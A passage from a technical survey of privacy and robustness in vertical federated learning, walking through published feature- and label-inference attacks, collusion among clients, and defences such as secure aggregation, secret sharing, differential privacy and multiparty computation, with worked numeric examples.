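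Now suppose the hospital knows the bank's features for two other borrowers. One has the features $(1,2)$ and the embedding $(4,3)$, and the other has the features $(2,1)$ and the embedding $(5,3)$. If the top row of the bank's model is $(a,b)$, then $a+2b=4$ and $2a+b=5$, so $a=2$ and $b=1$. The same calculation for the bottom row gives $(1,1)$. The hospital then has the bank's entire local model and can invert every borrower's embedding.

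The known pairs must be independent. A borrower with features $(2,4)$ adds no information beyond one with $(1,2)$, because a linear model doubles the embedding. For a linear model with $d$ features, the hospital needs $d$ independent pairs, or $d+1$ if the model also adds a constant.

Real local models are harder to invert, partly because they usually output fewer numbers than they take in. If the bank sent only the 8, the hospital would have one equation for two unknowns. Knowing that both features lie between 0 and 5 would narrow the possibilities to the line segment between $(1.5,5)$ and $(4,0)$. Correlated data could narrow them further. For example, if the hospital's records suggest that $x_1$ is about 3 for people like this borrower, $x_2$ must be about 2.

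Compressed-VFL adds two complications. Compression might round $(8,5)$ to $(8.5,4.5)$, and the hospital would then calculate the features as $(4,0.5)$, turning an error of 0.5 in each entry into errors of 1 and 1.5. The bank also keeps updating its local model, so the hospital should again rely on embeddings from the last rounds of training.

The server model alone isn't enough to recover the bank's features, because it gives the same prediction for the embedding $(8,5)$ whichever features produced it. To invert the embedding, a coalition needs the bank's local model, some known pairs of features and embeddings, or features of its own that correlate with the bank's.

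Compressed-VFL keeps the local model at the bank, but a coalition may obtain known pairs of features and embeddings by pooling its data. The insurer may have asked some customers for bank statements, even though it contributes no banking columns to the joint model. If those customers are in the matched table, the coalition can look up their embeddings in the bundles. Pooling also gives the coalition more columns to correlate with the bank's features.

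### When the label holder knows the whole model

In most published attacks on features, the attacker is instead the label holder. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo and colleagues assume that the label holder knows every parameter of the trained model, including those in the victim's part. It sees its own features and the predicted probabilities but not the victim's embeddings. They treat the label holder and any clients colluding with it as one party.

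Their equation-solving attack is for logistic regression, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features. If $z_m$ is the score for class $m$ and $v_m$ is the predicted probability, then

$$\ln v_m-\ln v_{m+1}=z_m-z_{m+1}$$

The attacker knows the left-hand side, all the weights and its own features, so only the victim's features are unknown. With $c$ classes there are $c-1$ such equations, so the attacker can generally recover up to $c-1$ unknown features exactly. In the paper's example, a bank knows a customer's age and income and receives probabilities for three classes. It calculates the customer's deposit as 8,011.8 and online shopping figure as 3.046. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the difference comes from rounding.

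On a dataset with 11 classes, the attack recovered 10 unknown features without error. The credit agency's model has only two classes, so each prediction gives one equation and reveals at most one unknown feature exactly.

When there are more unknowns than equations, Luo and colleagues pick the solution with the smallest sum of squares. In *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022) suggest a better choice for a two-party system in which the label holder knows the other party's parameters. The label holder finds all the solutions within the features' known ranges and guesses their Chebyshev centre, the centre of the smallest ball containing them all. This minimises the worst possible error. In the example where the bank sends only the 8, the centre of the line of solutions is $(2.75,2.5)$, close to the true $(3,2)$.

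Rassouli and colleagues also prove that if the victim has only one feature, a label holder that knows the signs of the parameters but not their values can recover that feature perfectly, given enough predictions.

A neural network gives no simple equations to solve, so Luo and colleagues train a generator to guess the missing features:

1. The generator takes the attacker's features for a person, plus some random numbers, and outputs a guess at the victim's features.
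2. The attacker runs the guess and its own features through the full model and compares the prediction with the real one.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator to reduce the difference, and repeats this over all the predictions it has recorded.

Every feature was scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, with logistic regression and 40% of the features unknown, the generator's mean squared error was 0.122, compared with 0.246 for random guesses.

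That comparison makes the attack look better than it is, because the spread of the random guesses adds between 0.06 and 0.08 to their error. Always guessing 0.5 would therefore give an error between 0.16 and 0.18. The generator beats this, but its typical error is still about a third of a feature's range.

The generator's advantage came almost entirely from correlations. When Luo and colleagues fed it only random numbers, without the attacker's own features, the error rose to 0.171, about what a constant guess of 0.5 would give. The error also rose with the victim's share of the features, which they varied from 10% to 60%. When a client joins the coalition, its columns become known to the attacker, so these results suggest that collusion makes the attack more accurate.

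### When the local model stays secret

A client in Compressed-VFL doesn't know the other clients' local models, so attacks that don't need those models are more relevant. *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) tests attacks with and without this knowledge in a two-party setting. When the label holder knows the whole model, the paper's attack optimises a separate guess for each person, and its error is at best two to three times lower than that of Luo and colleagues' attacks.

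When the label holder doesn't know the victim's model, the paper assumes that the label holder has a few of the victim's records. It might get these by colluding with some of the people the data describe. The label holder uses the records to build a substitute for the victim's model, then optimises its guesses of the victim's features on the substitute. The paper reports satisfactory results with fewer than 10 known records for logistic regression and fewer than 25 for neural networks. The label holder sees only the final probabilities in this attack, so a client that also had the embeddings would probably need no more records.

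Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *UIFV*, attack the embeddings directly. Their attacker is again the label holder in a two-party system. It follows the protocol and trains an inverse network $g$, which takes an embedding and outputs the features that produced it:

$$\min_{g}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|g(h_k^i)-x_k^i\big\|^2$$

To train $g$, the attacker needs $m$ examples of features paired with their embeddings. Yang and colleagues compare several ways to get them. The percentages below are the share of features the attacker recovered. A category counted as recovered if it was exactly right, and a number on a scale from −1 to 1 counted if it was within 0.2 of the true value.

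| What the attacker has | Bank marketing | Census income | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data, and the victim embeds it on request | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Similar data only | 95.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| Invented data, and the victim embeds it on request | 66.2% | 94.8% | 44.3% |
| A few of the victim's records | 90.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
| Nothing (random guesses) | 21.0% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

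An ordinary client can't ask the bank to embed data of its choice, so it can't use two of these methods. The method that uses a few known records otherwise needs only the embeddings, which Compressed-VFL sends to everyone. On CIFAR-10, eight known images were enough to reconstruct others with a structural similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical, and 64 raised this to 0.81.

The method with similar data alone makes direct use of the server model. The attacker has records of the same kind as the victim's, with labels, but no embeddings for them. It therefore trains a substitute local model $\tilde h_k$ that works well with the real server model:

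$$\min_{\tilde h_k}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(\theta_0;\,\tilde h_k(x_k^i),\,h_{-k}^i;\,y^i\big)$$

The server model is fitted to embeddings of a particular form, so the substitute learns to produce embeddings like the victim's. The attacker then trains the inverse network on the substitute and applies it to the victim's real embeddings. Yang and colleagues note that an ordinary client may struggle to train a good substitute. In Compressed-VFL, however, each client has the server model, which removes one of the main difficulties. A shared server model can therefore help a client with suitable data invert embeddings, although it can't invert them by itself.

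The client would also need the other clients' embeddings for the people in its similar data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the attacker was the only other party, so it could produce these itself. With four clients, a coalition of three could do the same, but a single client would lack some of them.

Their accuracy figures may also be higher than in a typical VFL system. The victim had half the columns, or roughly 7 to 12 features, and its local model turned them into an embedding of 100 numbers. An embedding that large can retain nearly everything about the record, whereas a shorter one would lose some of it.

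### When the label holder is malicious

*URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by a label holder that departs from the protocol. Before training, the attacker builds an encoder, which turns features into embeddings, and a decoder, which turns embeddings back into features. During training, it sends the clients false gradients that push their local models to imitate the encoder, so that the decoder can recover features from the clients' real embeddings. The attacker needs a set of complete, labeled records that is separate from the training data and was a tenth of its size in the main tests. Yao and colleagues report that the attack evaded existing detectors.

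The results vary a lot between datasets. On MNIST, with pixel values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.013, compared with 0.054 for the best earlier attack. On credit card records, it was 0.42. Yao and colleagues scaled those features to have a variance of 1, so always guessing the average should give an error of about 1. On network traffic records with the same scaling, the error was 1.38, which was lower than the earlier attacks' errors but apparently worse than guessing the average.

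As in Luo and colleagues' tests, the attacker did better when it had more features of its own. Its error in recovering 30% of the credit card features fell from 0.83 when it had no features of its own to 0.52 when it had the other 70%. It did worse when several clients each held some of the target features. On the network traffic data, the error rose from 1.38 with one victim to 1.98 with five.

A dishonest client in Compressed-VFL can't copy this attack. Each client calculates its own gradients, so other clients can influence them only through the embeddings they send. A malicious server has more power because it could change these gradients by sending the clients a false server model.

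None of these papers gives the attack to an ordinary client, so the table lists what a Compressed-VFL client would need in addition to what the protocol already sends it:

| Attack | Attacker in the paper | What the client would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Equation solving and the generator (Luo and colleagues) | Label holder, alone or with other clients | The victim's local model |
| Chebyshev centre (Rassouli and colleagues) | Label holder | The victim's parameters |
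| Substitute built from known records (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags) | Label holder | A few of the victim's records |
| Inverse network with known records (Yang and colleagues) | Label holder | A few of the victim's records |
| Inverse network with similar data (Yang and colleagues) | Label holder | Similar data, and the other clients' embeddings for the same people |
| False gradients (Yao and colleagues) | Malicious label holder | Control of the victim's gradients, and a set of complete records |

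### Reading a label from a gradient

Clients in Compressed-VFL already have the labels. Keeping the labels on the server and returning gradients to the clients would not keep the labels secret if the server model and the embeddings were still shared.

Suppose a client's embedding is a single number, to which the simple server model gives a weight of 0.5. The client runs its copy of the server model on everyone's embeddings for one borrower and gets a 0.7 chance of default. The gradient is the prediction minus the label, times the weight, so there are two possibilities:

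- If the label is 0, the gradient is $(0.7-0)\times0.5=0.35$.
- If the label is 1, the gradient is $(0.7-1)\times0.5=-0.15$.

If the server sends 0.35, the client knows that the borrower repaid. The two candidates differ by the weight, so small compression errors would matter only if the weight were close to zero.

The test also works for a server model with hidden layers and several classes. The client calculates the gradient that each label $c$ would produce and picks the one closest to the gradient $g_k$ it received:

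$$\hat y=\arg\min_{c}\;\left\|\frac{\partial}{\partial h_k}\ell\big(\theta_0;\,h_k,\,h_{-k};\,c\big)-g_k\right\|$$

With ten classes, this takes ten gradient calculations per person. It could fail if two labels produced nearly the same gradient for the client's block.

Revealing only a total over the mini-batch, as in P-2, may not help either. Suppose the client has one feature and a linear local model, and the mini-batch contains two borrowers. Ana has a predicted chance of default of 0.7 and a feature value of 1. Ben has a predicted chance of 0.4 and a feature value of 2. Each person's gradient for the local model is the gradient for the embedding times the feature, and the totals are:

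| | Ben repaid | Ben defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Ana repaid | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Ana defaulted | 0.25 | −0.75 |

All four totals are different, so the total reveals both labels. A larger mini-batch has too many combinations to list, but for this type of model the total depends linearly on the labels. The client can solve for the labels if its local model has at least as many parameters as there are people in the mini-batch, and the equations those parameters give are independent.

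A client that received no gradients could still predict each past borrower's label by running the server model on the embeddings it has collected. These predictions would match the true labels as often as the model is accurate.

### Label attacks that don't use the server model

Keeping the server model secret doesn't always protect the labels. With the simple two-class model, the gradients for borrowers who defaulted point in the opposite direction to those for borrowers who repaid. A client can therefore sort the borrowers into two groups without knowing the weights, and it needs only one known defaulter to identify which group defaulted.

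A client can also infer labels from gradients when the server has no trained model and only sums the clients' outputs and converts the totals to probabilities. If the probabilities for three classes are $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ and the second class is correct, the gradient is $(0.5,-0.7,0.2)$, and the only negative entry marks the label. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method is up to 100% accurate for clients that receive a separate gradient for each person.

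Labels are harder to recover when the server has a trained model with several classes. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-tested two older attacks in this setting. Their attacker is a single honest-but-curious client that knows nothing about the server model. In the clustering attack, the client groups its own embeddings and assumes each group is a class. In the model-completion attack, it adds an output layer to its local model and fine-tunes the result on a few labelled samples.

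In the results below, one client holds all the features and the server holds only the labels. The last column is the joint model's accuracy in the model-completion tests.

| | Clustering | Model completion | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.5% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.7% | 29.6% | 60.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 72.5% |
| SVHN | 20.5% | 64.5% | 88.9% |
| GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign) | 36.3% | 64.7% | 72.6% |

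A client that ran a shared server model on everyone's embeddings would get roughly the joint model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this is twice the accuracy of model completion, and the client wouldn't need any labelled samples or gradients.

Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the joint model storing most of its label information in the server model rather than the local models. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the label, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The highest value in the server model was between 13 and 307 times the highest value in the local models, and the ratio grew as they added clients. If they are right, a protocol that shares the server model gives clients the part of the joint model most useful for inferring labels.

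They also argue that the attacks work well only when the classes match natural groups in the data, such as the ten digits. To test this, they kept the images but gave the model new tasks with fewer classes. On one of these tasks, telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, the score for model completion fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

This fall is misleading because the scores for the new tasks are rescaled accuracies. Random guessing gets 50% on a two-class task and 10% on the original one, so Liu, Xu and colleagues divide the two-class accuracy by 50% and multiply it by 10%. On that scale, a perfect attack would score only 20%. A score of 18.7% means the attacker inferred about 93% of the odd-or-even labels correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on the original digits.

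The argument is more convincing for harder images. On SVHN, the clustering attack was twice as good as random guessing on the original task and slightly worse than guessing on the task with the fewest classes. A credit model may be closer to SVHN, since borrowers who default probably don't form a natural group in a hospital's records.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues propose a new attack, LEA, for a client that has no labelled samples. It knows the number of classes and has features that form clusters. The attack works as follows:

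1. The client groups its samples into as many clusters as there are classes.
2. It lists the ways of assigning the labels to the clusters and trains a simulated model for one round under each assignment.
3. It compares the gradients from each simulation with the real gradients from the first round of VFL training, and keeps the assignment that gives the closest match.
4. It finishes training the matching model and uses it to predict the labels.

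With ten classes, there are over 3.6 million possible assignments. A faster version of the attack splits the problem into two-class tasks, so the number of simulations grows with the cube of the number of classes. When the server has a trained model, the client must create a substitute for it, and the comparison relies on both models starting with parameters of the same sign.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues report that LEA improves accuracy by 50% to 90% over earlier attacks when the client has no labelled data, but that its success depends largely on the quality of the clusters. They cite clustering methods that reach 97.8% on MNIST and 79% on CIFAR-10, so clustering could work better than it did in Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests, which used a simpler method to group the embeddings. A client with the real server model could test each person's gradient directly, without clustering or simulations,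 even if its own features formed no clusters.

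## Defences that hide the model and the embeddings

The simplest defence against a client with white-box knowledge of the server model is to stop sending it the model. The agency would go back to the basic protocol and return only gradients. Clients could then no longer take local steps, which made training nearly 17 times faster in Castiglia and colleagues' simulation of parties across the globe, so training would be much slower for distant parties.

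Going back to gradients can reveal labels, and it still lets a malicious client send false embeddings. Liu and Jiang's attacker never saw the server model but did almost as well as an attacker that trained its substitute model on the real data.

### Returning losses instead of gradients

Wang and colleagues withhold the gradients as well. In their cascaded hybrid protocol, a client finds out how to change its local model by trying small random changes:

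1. The client picks some samples and runs its local model on them twice, once with its current parameters $\theta_k$ and once with $\theta_k+\mu u$. Here $u$ is a random direction and $\mu$ is a small number (0.001 in the experiments). It sends both sets of embeddings.
2. The server combines each set with the latest embeddings it has from the other clients, and returns the two losses, $\ell$ and $\hat\ell$.
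3. The client estimates its gradient from the difference and updates its local model.
4. The server updates its own model with ordinary gradients, which never leave the server.

If the client draws $u$ from a standard normal distribution, the estimate is

$$\hat\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell=\frac{\hat\ell-\ell}{\mu}\,u$$

For example, if the loss falls from 1.200 to 1.198, the fraction is −2, so the client moves its parameters in the direction $u$. An eavesdropper who intercepts the losses can't calculate this update because they don't know $u$.

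Each pair of losses gives information about only one direction, and a client model has as many independent directions as parameters, so training slows as the client models grow. Wang and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of order $d_*/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, where $d_*$ is the number of parameters in the largest client model. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the server model, so the protocol suits small client models and a large server model.

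The experiments followed that pattern, and accuracy fell only slightly. With four clients on MNIST, the protocol reached 96.4%, compared with 97.7% for two protocols that return gradients. On a set of film reviews it reached 89.6% instead of 90.5%, but the client ran only the first layer of a language model. A hospital with a full image network would probably lose more accuracy. Clients also can't take local steps, since every update needs new losses from the server. They save some time because they don't have to wait for one another.

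The security analysis covers "honest-but-colluded" clients and a server that colludes with some of them. For each attack known at the time, the analysis lists something the attacker would lack, such as the gradients, the server model or knowledge of the task. This is a useful check, but it doesn't limit what a new attack could do. The argument is weaker for features than for labels, because the server still receives every embedding as plain numbers. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't know the victim's local model. Yang and colleagues' later attack doesn't need that knowledge, so a server could train the attack's inverse network if a colluding client supplied a few of the victim's records.

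Wang and colleagues also tested label inference on MNIST with a server that only sums the clients' outputs. A curious client that received gradients inferred every label. When it received losses instead, it inferred 11.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

That test gave the attacker one query. With ten classes, a client could change one entry of its output at a time and see whether the loss rises or falls. Ten comparisons give the sign of every entry in the gradient, and with this type of server the only negative entry corresponds to the label. Averaging the loss over 64 people doesn't prevent this, since a malicious client can change one person's output and leave the other 63 unchanged. Clients in this protocol choose which samples to send, so the server would have to limit repeated queries itself.

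### What three clients can subtract

In both protocols, the server sees each client's embeddings. Secure aggregation hides them, provided the server model sums them. It could also make a relaxed protocol safer while keeping local steps. The server would broadcast its model and the sum of the embeddings for each person, and a client would subtract its old embedding from that sum and add its new one.

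Suppose the four clients' embeddings for one person are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The clients' pairwise masks cancel, so the server learns only the total, 2.4. If the clients who hold 0.8, 0.6 and the first 0.5 collude and know the total, they calculate

$$2.4-(0.8+0.6+0.5)=0.5$$

and have the fourth client's embedding. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the coalition uses only its own inputs and the result that the protocol is meant to reveal.

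If only the clients with 0.8 and 0.6 collude, they learn that the other two embeddings add up to 1.0. They can't work out each value, but if every embedding lies between −1 and 1, they can tell that neither is negative. If the total of all four had been 3.3, the other two would have added up to 1.9, and each would have been at least 0.9.

Tran and colleagues describe the masks as differences between random whole numbers, without making the results wrap round at a maximum, so a masked value can reveal the original. For example, with two clients, values from 0 to 9 and masks from −9 to 9, a masked value of 18 could only come from a 9. Wrapping the numbers round, as a clock does with hours, removes this leak.

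Secure aggregation doesn't stop a malicious client and can make one harder to catch. If the fourth client sends 30 instead of 0.5, the server receives a total of 31.9 and can't tell which client caused it. A server usually has to inspect embeddings individually to filter out false ones, and secure aggregation prevents this.

### How secret sharing sets a limit on collusion

If a client drops out under simple masking, its masks no longer cancel and the total is useless. *FedVS* (Li, Yao and Liu, 2023) uses secret sharing to handle both slow clients and collusion. Secret sharing splits a number into shares so that enough shareholders can reconstruct it together, while a small enough group learns nothing.

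Suppose the bank wants to share a feature with the value 5. It picks a random number, say 3, and draws the line $5+3x$. The four clients get the heights of the line at $x=1,2,3,4$, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. A client with one height can't tell where the line starts, because lines with any starting point pass through it. Two clients can draw the line and read off the 5. If the bank adds a second random term, the line becomes a curve that takes three clients to reconstruct. (The real scheme uses whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.)

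In FedVS, clients share both their features and their local models in this way. If the bank's local model multiplies the feature by 2, the bank could hide this weight in the line $2+x$, with the shares 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each client multiplies its two shares, and the products are 24, 44, 70 and 102. They lie on the curve

$$(5+3x)(2+x)=10+11x+3x^2$$

which starts at 10, the bank's embedding. Three points determine this curve, so the server needs replies from only three of the four clients. In the full protocol, each client adds up its products for all the clients before replying, and the server recovers only the sum of the embeddings.

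Li and colleagues write $T$ for the number of colluding clients the scheme must withstand and $K$ for the number of pieces into which each client cuts its data to save work. They prove that any $T$ clients learn nothing about the others' features or local models from their shares. The server needs

$$2(K+T-1)+1$$

replies. If clients don't cut up their data ($K=1$), this comes to $2T+1$, so the coalition must always be a minority. Four clients can withstand one curious client but not two. Sixteen can withstand seven, if all but one of the sixteen reply on time. Pairwise masks among sixteen clients would still keep the last two embeddings apart if the other fourteen colluded.

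A coalition that exceeds the limit may get much more than embeddings. The shares encode every client's raw features and local model, so any $K+T$ clients can reconstruct them. In the example, two clients are enough. This is worse than Compressed-VFL, which sends embeddings to everyone but never distributes anything from which two clients could directly calculate the bank's records. Li and colleagues set $T$ to 1 in their main comparisons.

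The proof also covers only the shares. Clients still receive gradients with respect to the average embedding. These gradients can leak labels, and the scheme isn't designed to prevent that.

Raising $T$ slows the system, because the server has to wait for more clients. The clients' models can also use only additions and multiplications, because no other operations work on the shares. On FashionMNIST with four clients, a three-layer polynomial model reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for a convolutional network. A difference of three percentage points would matter in many applications, although Li and colleagues call such results comparable.

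### Adding noise to the embeddings

Even a perfectly computed sum reveals something about the numbers in it. Tran and colleagues therefore combine secure aggregation with DP in PBM-VFL. Each client replaces every entry of its embedding with the result of some biased coin flips. For an entry $x$ between −1 and 1, the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\beta x$, and the client flips it $b$ times. The server learns the total number of heads, $\hat q$, and estimates the sum of the $M$ clients' entries as

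$$\tilde s=\frac{1}{\beta b}\left(\hat q-\frac{bM}{2}\right)$$

For the same embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5), with $\beta=0.1$ and $b=16$, the first client's coin lands heads 58% of the time, so its expected number of heads is 9.28. The expected total for all four clients is 35.84. Subtracting 32, the number expected from fair coins, and dividing by 1.6 gives 2.4, the correct sum. However, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.5, which is larger than the sum. Training can still work because much of the noise averages out over many people and steps.

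Tran and colleagues' guarantee depends on the assumption that the parties don't collude. The bound on what the server can learn about one client is proportional to $b\beta^2/M$. It shrinks as the number of clients, $M$, grows, because the noise from each client's coin flips helps to hide the others' embeddings. If three of four clients collude with the server, they can subtract their own results, leaving the fourth protected only by its own noise. The standard deviation of the noise then falls to about 1.25, and the bound becomes four times as large. The remaining noise still prevents the coalition from learning the exact embedding. But the client flips new coins each time it processes a person's data, so if its embedding for that person stayed the same over 41 passes through the data, averaging would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2.

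Ordinary DP compares two datasets that differ in one person's record, whereas Tran and colleagues' "feature privacy" compares two that differ in all of one client's columns, for every person. Feature privacy would suit a hospital that wants to protect its whole database.

The proof seems to support the stated bound only for what a client contributes about one person, which is valuable but much less than protecting its whole table. The proof first limits what the noisy sum for one person reveals about one client's part of it. It then applies the same limit to the client's entire table, using a rule for computations on separate groups of people. That rule requires the two datasets being compared to differ in only one of the groups. Under feature privacy they differ in all of them, so the privacy losses should add up across people.

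The bound contains an unspecified constant, so the paper gives privacy levels as $b$ and $\beta$ rather than as a single standard number. The product $b\beta^2$ can still be used to compare settings, and a higher value means less privacy in each pass through the data. Tran and colleagues measured how many passes a model with four clients needed to reach 80% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without privacy or compression it needed 21. The last column multiplies $b\beta^2$ by the number of passes, because the bound grows with each pass:

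| $b$ | $\beta$ | $b\beta^2$ | Passes needed | Relative total privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 30 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 38 | 6.8 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 41 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 54 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 442 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 411 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Never reached | – |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Never reached | – |

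The two noisiest settings that reached the target accuracy had the largest total privacy loss because they needed many more passes. Parties that train to a fixed accuracy would therefore do better with moderate noise. With $b=16$ and $\beta$ at 0.10 or 0.15, test accuracy was almost the same as without privacy protection.

A malicious client gains from this design. Honest embeddings lie between −1 and 1, but a client that always reports 16 heads out of 16 adds $(16-8)/1.6=5$ to the estimated sum, five times the largest honest embedding. An honest client could in principle report the same number, and secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing which client reported it.

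### Releasing a noisy server model

Jin and colleagues add the noise later, to the gradients of the server model, and use MPC for the computation before that point. They replace the single server with three. To share an embedding of 0.5, a client could split it into the random pieces 0.9, −1.2 and 0.8, and give each server a different pair. No server can reconstruct the embedding alone, but any two can. The label holder shares the labels the same way.

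In the simplest version, the clients use local models that they have already trained and no longer change:

1. Each client computes its embeddings for everyone and sends the shares once, before joint training starts.
2. The servers calculate, on the shares, how each person's data would change the server model.
3. They scale down any person's gradient that exceeds a set length, add up the gradients in the mini-batch, and add noise. They generate this noise jointly, so no single server knows it.
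4. They update the server model, which stays split into shares until training ends. Then they publish it.

Clients can therefore see the server model, as in a relaxed protocol, but the noise limits how much it reveals about the people in the training data. A number called $\varepsilon$ sets this limit. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most about 2.7, apart from a small allowance for failure. Higher values mean weaker protection.

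DP usually gives more protection when nobody knows which people are in each mini-batch, but VFL clients know the order of the records from alignment. In one version of the protocol, the servers secretly shuffle the shares before every pass. Another version keeps the order and correlates the noise across steps so that part of it cancels out.

Another version also trains the local models. The servers send each client a noisy total of the gradients for one layer of its model, and the client solves a system of linear equations to estimate each person's gradient. A client could use the same kind of calculation to recover labels from an exact mini-batch total, but here the noise limits what the client can learn from the solution.

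Jin and colleagues tested two clients, each with half of every image, on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. The clients had first trained their local models on one of two public image collections, ImageNet or CIFAR-100. The table shows test accuracy after 20 passes. For the version that trains local models, it gives the better of two settings:

| Dataset and earlier training | No privacy | Shuffled, $\varepsilon=1$ | Shuffled, $\varepsilon=10$ | Local models trained, $\varepsilon=1$ | Local models trained, $\varepsilon=10$ |
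|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 90.0% | 69.4% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 91.4% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 77.5% | 81.4% |
| EMNIST, ImageNet | 94.1% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| EMNIST, CIFAR-100 | 93.8% | 78.6% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 80.2% |

Accuracy falls by between 10 and 21 percentage points, but noise may not explain most of the loss. With shuffling and local models from CIFAR-100, raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy by only half a point. The version without privacy also trains the local models in full, so freezing them in the private version probably causes a large part of the gap.

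Adding noise to the gradients worked far better than adding it to each embedding. On CIFAR-10 after 100 passes at $\varepsilon=1$, noisy embeddings gave 10.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the shuffled version reached 63.7%. The shuffled version had only a small advantage over some other methods, and FedBCD, in which clients take several local steps, did slightly better in another test at $\varepsilon=1$, with 68.2% against 66.7%.

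Training the local models usually improved the correlated-noise version by less than one percentage point and took much longer. With the servers on a fast local network, a mini-batch of CIFAR-10 images took 14.6 seconds with frozen local models and 132.8 seconds with trained ones. At those speeds, 20 passes over the training data would take more than a day with frozen models and more than nine days with trained ones. Jin and colleagues ran the MPC on a single thread of a laptop, so server hardware might be faster. However, their times exclude the time the servers need to prepare random numbers in advance.

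The frozen version is the strongest of these designs against curious clients. Clients receive nothing during training, and colluding clients can't subtract the noise because none of them produced it. But this protection depends on who runs the servers, because the proof that the inputs stay secret covers only one corrupted server. If the hospital and the insurer each ran a server, they could collude to reconstruct every embedding and label.

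Jin and colleagues also tested membership inference. This attack is useful mainly to outsiders, because clients already know from alignment who is in the training data. At $\varepsilon=8$, the attack's score fell from 0.68 to at most 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The noise doesn't protect predictions from a malicious client, because DP only limits what the model reveals about past borrowers. If the agency uses the published model, a client has white-box knowledge of the model it wants to fool and can calculate a false embedding for a new applicant, just as it could in Compressed-VFL.

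Jin and colleagues assume that clients and servers follow the protocol. They argue that different organisations would run the servers and that the legal and reputational damage from cheating would outweigh the gain, though this wouldn't deter an intruder. They note that the servers could switch to actively secure MPC, which guards against parties that depart from the protocol.

Actively secure MPC can force the servers to compute correctly on the shares they receive, but it can't ensure that a client's input is true. If the hospital shares −1 instead of 0.5, the servers will train on −1. The clients run their local models outside the MPC, so the servers can't check that an embedding came from the agreed model. Moving the local models into the MPC would fix this, but it would require much more computation and communication, and the hospital could still enter a false medical record.

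Freezing the local models makes some backdoors harder to plant. The attacker in HASSLE uses each gradient it receives to improve its false embedding, and it would receive none if the local models were frozen. But the coalition in Lee and colleagues' attack chooses its samples before training and needs nothing from the server, so it could still put its trigger into the shares it sends at the start.

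## Defences that tolerate false embeddings

Secrecy can't stop a client from lying about its own data. Some defences are therefore designed to predict correctly even when a few embeddings are false. This works only if the other clients' embeddings contain enough information to expose or outweigh the false ones.

### The limit on every defence

Suppose up to $f$ clients lie, and the server doesn't know which ones. In the earlier four-client example, the server approves a loan if the weighted sum of the embeddings is positive. Even with $f=1$, it may be unable to tell two applicants apart:

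| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara, honest embeddings | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Approve |
| Dan, honest embeddings | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reject |
| What the server receives | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unknown |

The server can receive the last row if Cara applies and client 1 lies, or if Dan applies and client 2 lies. It has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong, however good its detector is.

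The same problem arises whenever two honest inputs with different labels differ in at most $2f$ blocks. Those blocks can be split into two groups of at most $f$. A coalition that controls the first group can replace the first input's values there with the second input's. A coalition that controls the second group can replace the second input's values there with the first input's. Both coalitions produce the same mixture of the two inputs.

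A server can classify every input correctly only if any two honest inputs with different labels differ in at least $2f+1$ blocks, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients. With four clients, and so four blocks, tolerating one malicious client requires a difference of at least three blocks. Tolerating two would require five, which is impossible. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest case, in which two inputs differ in a single block and the attacker corrupts that block. A proof in *Supplemental Material for CoPur* relies on the general $2f+1$ requirement.

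The limit applies when the server has only the embeddings to judge by. An agency with independent reasons to trust client 2 would know that client 1 had lied about Cara.

VFL often lacks the redundancy this requires, because organisations join a project to contribute information that the others don't have. The more of this information a client contributes, the less the others can check what it sends. For example, if only the hospital knows about an illness that makes default likely, two people may differ only in the hospital's block, and the hospital can lie about either of them without contradicting the other clients' data.

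A defence can still do well on average, because the limit applies only to inputs that have such a near-twin. Even if a defence is highly accurate in a test, there may be some applicants whom no server could protect.

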